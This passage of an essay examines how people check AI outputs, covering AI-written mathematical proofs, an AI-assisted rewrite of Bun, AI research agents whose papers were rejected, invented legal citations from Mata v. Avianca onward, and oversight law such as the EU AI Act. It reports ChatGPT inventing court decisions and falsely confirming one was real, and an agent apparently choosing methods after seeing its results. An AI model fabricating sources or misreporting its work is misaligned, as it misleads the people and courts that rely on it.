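On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some of them with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson wrote on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized* that he thought hardly any human had yet understood any of the proofs. One of the proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, on which his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for much of her career. She told him the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the proof claimed, and it put together an answer from statements scattered through the paper.

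Moshkovitz was therefore using an AI system to understand an AI system's proof. The Lean certificate protects her from believing a false theorem, but not from misunderstanding how the proof works, because Lean didn't check Astra's explanation. To be sure the explanation is right, she would have to follow the argument herself.

The month before, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A person's solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof until a student could learn it from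 a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of rushed solutions will leave nobody to do that work.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages that no one can fully absorb alone. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs as they have interpreted long human ones.

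Nguyen's example shows that mathematicians can accept a theorem that none of them fully understands, but each part of that classification had an author who understood it when he wrote it. An AI proof may have no such person for any part, so the work of understanding it starts from scratch. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did that work for 3SUM, at least for themselves, and wrote their paper so that others could follow.

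For someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, a Lean proof whose statement has been carefully read is as well tested as an output can be. It is a judged product once somebody has read the statement and takes responsibility for it. That person may still be unable to explain why the theorem is true, like Lackey's oncologist, who knows a diagnosis but not how her colleague reached it.

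### A million lines that nobody could have read

Software engineers can't usually prove that a large program is correct, but they can run it. Developers download Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner disclosed on Bun's blog (2026) that he worked for Anthropic, which had bought Bun. He wanted to stop recurring crashes caused by the program using memory it had already released, and Rust can detect many such errors before the program runs.

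According to the Russian news report *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), Bun's original code had 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and added more than a million lines in 11 days. One agent wrote code, two others looked for errors in it, and another made the corrections. Sumner estimated that three developers would have needed about a year.

Sumner would have had to read about 3,800 lines an hour, day and night, to get through a million in 11 days. He relied mainly on tests instead. Bun already had a large set of them. Each test runs part of the program and compares the result with the correct one. The Rust version passed them all on six computer platforms, and the team didn't remove or skip any.

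These tests were a real check because they were written for the old program. If Claude had written both the tests and the new code, it might have made the same mistake in both, and the code would still have passed. A translation is also unusually easy to test because it should do exactly what the original does, whereas a new program has no older version to compare it with.

Tests can only catch errors in behaviour that somebody thought to test. The team later found 19 faults that the old version didn't have, and says it has fixed them. About 4% of the new code is marked "unsafe", so Rust's usual protection against memory errors doesn't fully apply there. After the port, the team carried out 11 rounds of security review and continuously tested the code with random inputs.

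Two developers outside the project doubted that it had gone as well as Sumner suggested. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that by 27 July the team had not published a stable release of the Rust version. The number of proposed changes from the project's AI account that nobody had accepted or rejected had grown from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475, an increase of about 67 a day. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists release dates that the team announced and missed, up to the middle of August. He quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes now came from "Claude prompting Claude".

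The backlog suggests that the agents could produce changes much faster than the team could decide about them. A late release can still be a good sign, because it may mean that people are refusing to publish something they aren't satisfied with, and the unanswered proposals have not been accepted. But the Rust version was in use inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code by July, so some users depended on it before there was a stable release.

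### Two studies that their readers rejected

No test suite can establish that a piece of research is worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that people had already studied in papers not yet published. The people who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work on the six-point scale that AI conferences use. They gave one study a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

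One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, noted that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The other, David Africa, thought the experiments were bizarre and that the agent seemed to have chosen its methods after seeing the results. Both found the writing so dense that it hid what the agent had done.

Nguyen's objection, that a few failures can't show that every attempt would fail, requires no knowledge of the field. But the prose made the faulty inference hard to find. The two reviewers had spent months on the same questions and knew what a good answer would involve, though they may also have been hard to please because they were comparing the agents' approach with their own. The two papers show that a paper can look finished and still have serious flaws that a knowledgeable person finds by reading closely. Two papers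 are too few to show how often such agents fail, and newer systems may do better.

### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions in which courts had extended the time limit.

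According to Judge Kevin Castel's opinion of June 2023, Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, then asked for cases supporting that argument, and then for more of them. He never asked whether the argument was right. Like the questioners of Clever Hans, he had made clear which answer he wanted, and ChatGPT supplied decisions that didn't exist, with judges' names and quotations.

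Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. LoDuca read this one for style and flow but looked up none of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the decisions. The judge couldn't find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, and the lawyers filed the text it generated. The judge later called the legal reasoning in one of these decisions gibberish. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether that case was real, and it answered that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. He had already failed to find it in the database his firm used, but assumed the database was incomplete.

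The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented decision. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he punished the lawyers for standing by the invented cases after they had reason to doubt them. He would have taken a different view if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

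LoDuca took responsibility for the filing without judging it, although his signature was supposed to guarantee that he had. Schwartz tried to check the citations, but he asked the same system that had produced them. Looking them up elsewhere would have taken very little effort compared with the harm it could prevent. He should also have treated a failed search as grounds for rejecting a citation, but he blamed the database instead, so no result could have changed his mind.

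### Counting invented citations

Many lawyers have since done the same thing, despite the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. The database passed 1,000 entries in the first half of 2026. More than half of the people involved were representing themselves and may have had no access to a legal database.

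Courts have responded in different ways:

| Case | What happened | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, California, May 2025 | Two law firms filed a brief with invented cases | About $31,000 towards the other side's costs |
| *Shahid v. Esaam*, Georgia, June 2025 | A trial judge signed an order that cited invented cases | $2,500 fine for the lawyer, and the order set aside |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, July 2025 | One lawyer added invented citations and colleagues didn't check them | Public reprimand and removal from the case for three lawyers |
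| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California, September 2025 | Nearly all the quotations from earlier cases in a brief were invented | $10,000 fine for the lawyer |

Unlike most AI outputs, every court filing has at least one reader with a strong motive to reject it. Even so, the nonexistent cases cited in the *Lacey* brief nearly went unnoticed. Michael Wilner, the retired judge deciding the dispute, wrote that the brief had persuaded him, or at least interested him, and that he found out the cases didn't exist only when he looked them up to learn more. In *Shahid*, the trial judge didn't look up the cases, and the invented ones stayed in a court order until the other side appealed.

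The database could be growing without lawyers becoming more careless. If ten times as many filings involved AI, and judges and opponents became twice as likely to notice an invented case, the number of decisions would rise twentyfold even if lawyers checked citations as often as before. To estimate how often lawyers file unread citations, someone would have to draw a random sample of filings, find out which involved AI, and look up every case they cite.

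### A report on automated penalties

Government departments also buy written work that few people will read closely. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed a computer system that Australia's employment department uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department paid about A$440,000 for the report and published it that year.

Christopher Rudge, who teaches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. The title was outside her field, and the book didn't exist. He also found other invented references and a quotation that didn't appear in the court judgment the report cited for it.

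In October, the department published a corrected version in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, on the department's own computer system, for part of the work. The firm did not publicly blame the model for the errors. It agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee but maintained that the corrections changed none of the findings or recommendations.

That defence is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the false references could be removed without affecting any finding, they had not been supporting the findings. There may have been sound evidence elsewhere, such as in the department's records and the system's code. But readers of such reports often have to judge them by their references, and anyone who did so here would have been misled about how well the report was supported.

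Rudge checked the report in the same way that the two reviewers checked the agents' research, since all three knew the subject well enough to find a claim suspicious. The reviewers read the work before anyone used it, while Rudge was an outsider who happened to read a published report. Deloitte and the department each had an earlier chance to look up the references.

### Debts calculated by averaging

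The misquoted judgment concerned a much worse failure, the Australian scheme known as Robodebt. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to recover benefits that it believed people had received by under-reporting their income. The system contained no machine learning. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as her income for every fortnight of the year.

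Suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, which is simpler than the actual rules. A woman earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly claims full benefits for the 13 fortnights in which she earns nothing. Her income averages A$650 a fortnight over the year, so the system calculates that she was entitled to A$275 less in each of those 13 fortnights and assigns her a debt of A$3,575, although she owes nothing.

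Payslips for the fortnights in question would have revealed the mistake. Officials had the power to ask employers for them and had often done so under earlier arrangements. Under Robodebt, the department instead sent the person a letter asking her to explain the difference. The averaged figure was an estimate and should have prompted an inquiry, but if she didn't reply or couldn't find her old payslips, the department generally treated it as her income and demanded the money.

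Some people rejected the system's outputs. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal and accepted the rulings for the people concerned, but kept using the method on everyone else. Government lawyers had also warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. A federal judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

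Many of the officials who sent the letters had neither the time nor the authority to check the figures, so they were not necessarily careless. At first, the people who received the letters had to answer for the debts. The government repaid the money only after legal action. In 2023, more than three years after the scheme ended, a royal commission reported on who had been responsible.

### Which cases become known

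These cases came to light because somebody could prove that an output was wrong. Anyone with a legal database can show that a decision doesn't exist, but showing that a lawyer has misdescribed a real one takes careful reading. If an AI system leads a lawyer to choose a weak argument with genuine citations, probably nobody will find out. Published cases therefore contain far more invented sources than subtle mistakes, whatever the true proportions are.

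Unread outputs that happen to be correct almost never become cases. The officer who pastes in a correct figure of 23% won't appear in the news or before a judge, although she does what LoDuca did. We can't tell from the known cases whether passing on an output unread leads to trouble one time in ten or one time in ten thousand.

The well-checked cases are also a selected sample. A mathematician who solves a famous problem with AI can expect experts to examine every line, so she has good reason to check her work and describe how she did it. Someone who submits a minor AI-written result without reading it has no reason to mention that in the paper.

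A case is much better evidence about how a failure happened. One case is enough to show that someone can sign off on an output without checking it, or that an official can have the power to reject an output but no practical way to use that power. Unlike researchers, courts and inquiries can also require people to produce documents and explain their actions.

### Who made the decision

When an institution routinely uses a system's outputs, it can be unclear whether a person has made a decision. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. A company can try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the system produces.

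The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete the data behind it. SCHUFA told her only in general terms how it calculated scores. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

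The court held that the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, because people would otherwise have no effective protection. The lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would say that it hadn't decided anything. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the law's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent, to calculate these scores.

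The court looked at how much lenders relied on the score, which is not quite the same as whether they judged it. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, that rate could mean that its staff approve the refusals unread, or that they examine each file and nearly always agree. European data protection regulators came closer to this distinction in their 2018 guidance, where they counted human involvement only if it was more than a token gesture and came from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Officials who sent out Robodebt letters would often have failed that test.

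Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them. These include many of the systems used in credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

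The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. An amending package, the Digital Omnibus, postpones this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness may not be enough, since neither Skitka's instructions to verify nor the training of the physicians in Pakistan prevented errors. The power to reverse an output matters more, but only if the person has the time and information to judge when to use it. For example, a benefits officer who can reject an output but has no payslips to check it against could do little except guess.

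Article 14 sets stricter requirements for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. The separation is important, since a second person didn't help in Skitka's experiment, where the pairs worked together, but did in Berger and colleagues' simulations, where the second person worked independently. Two officers would provide a real check if each compared the photographs before learning what the system or the other officer had concluded. If the second officer just adds her name after seeing that the first has confirmed the match, she is relying on a colleague's work without checking it, as LoDuca did.
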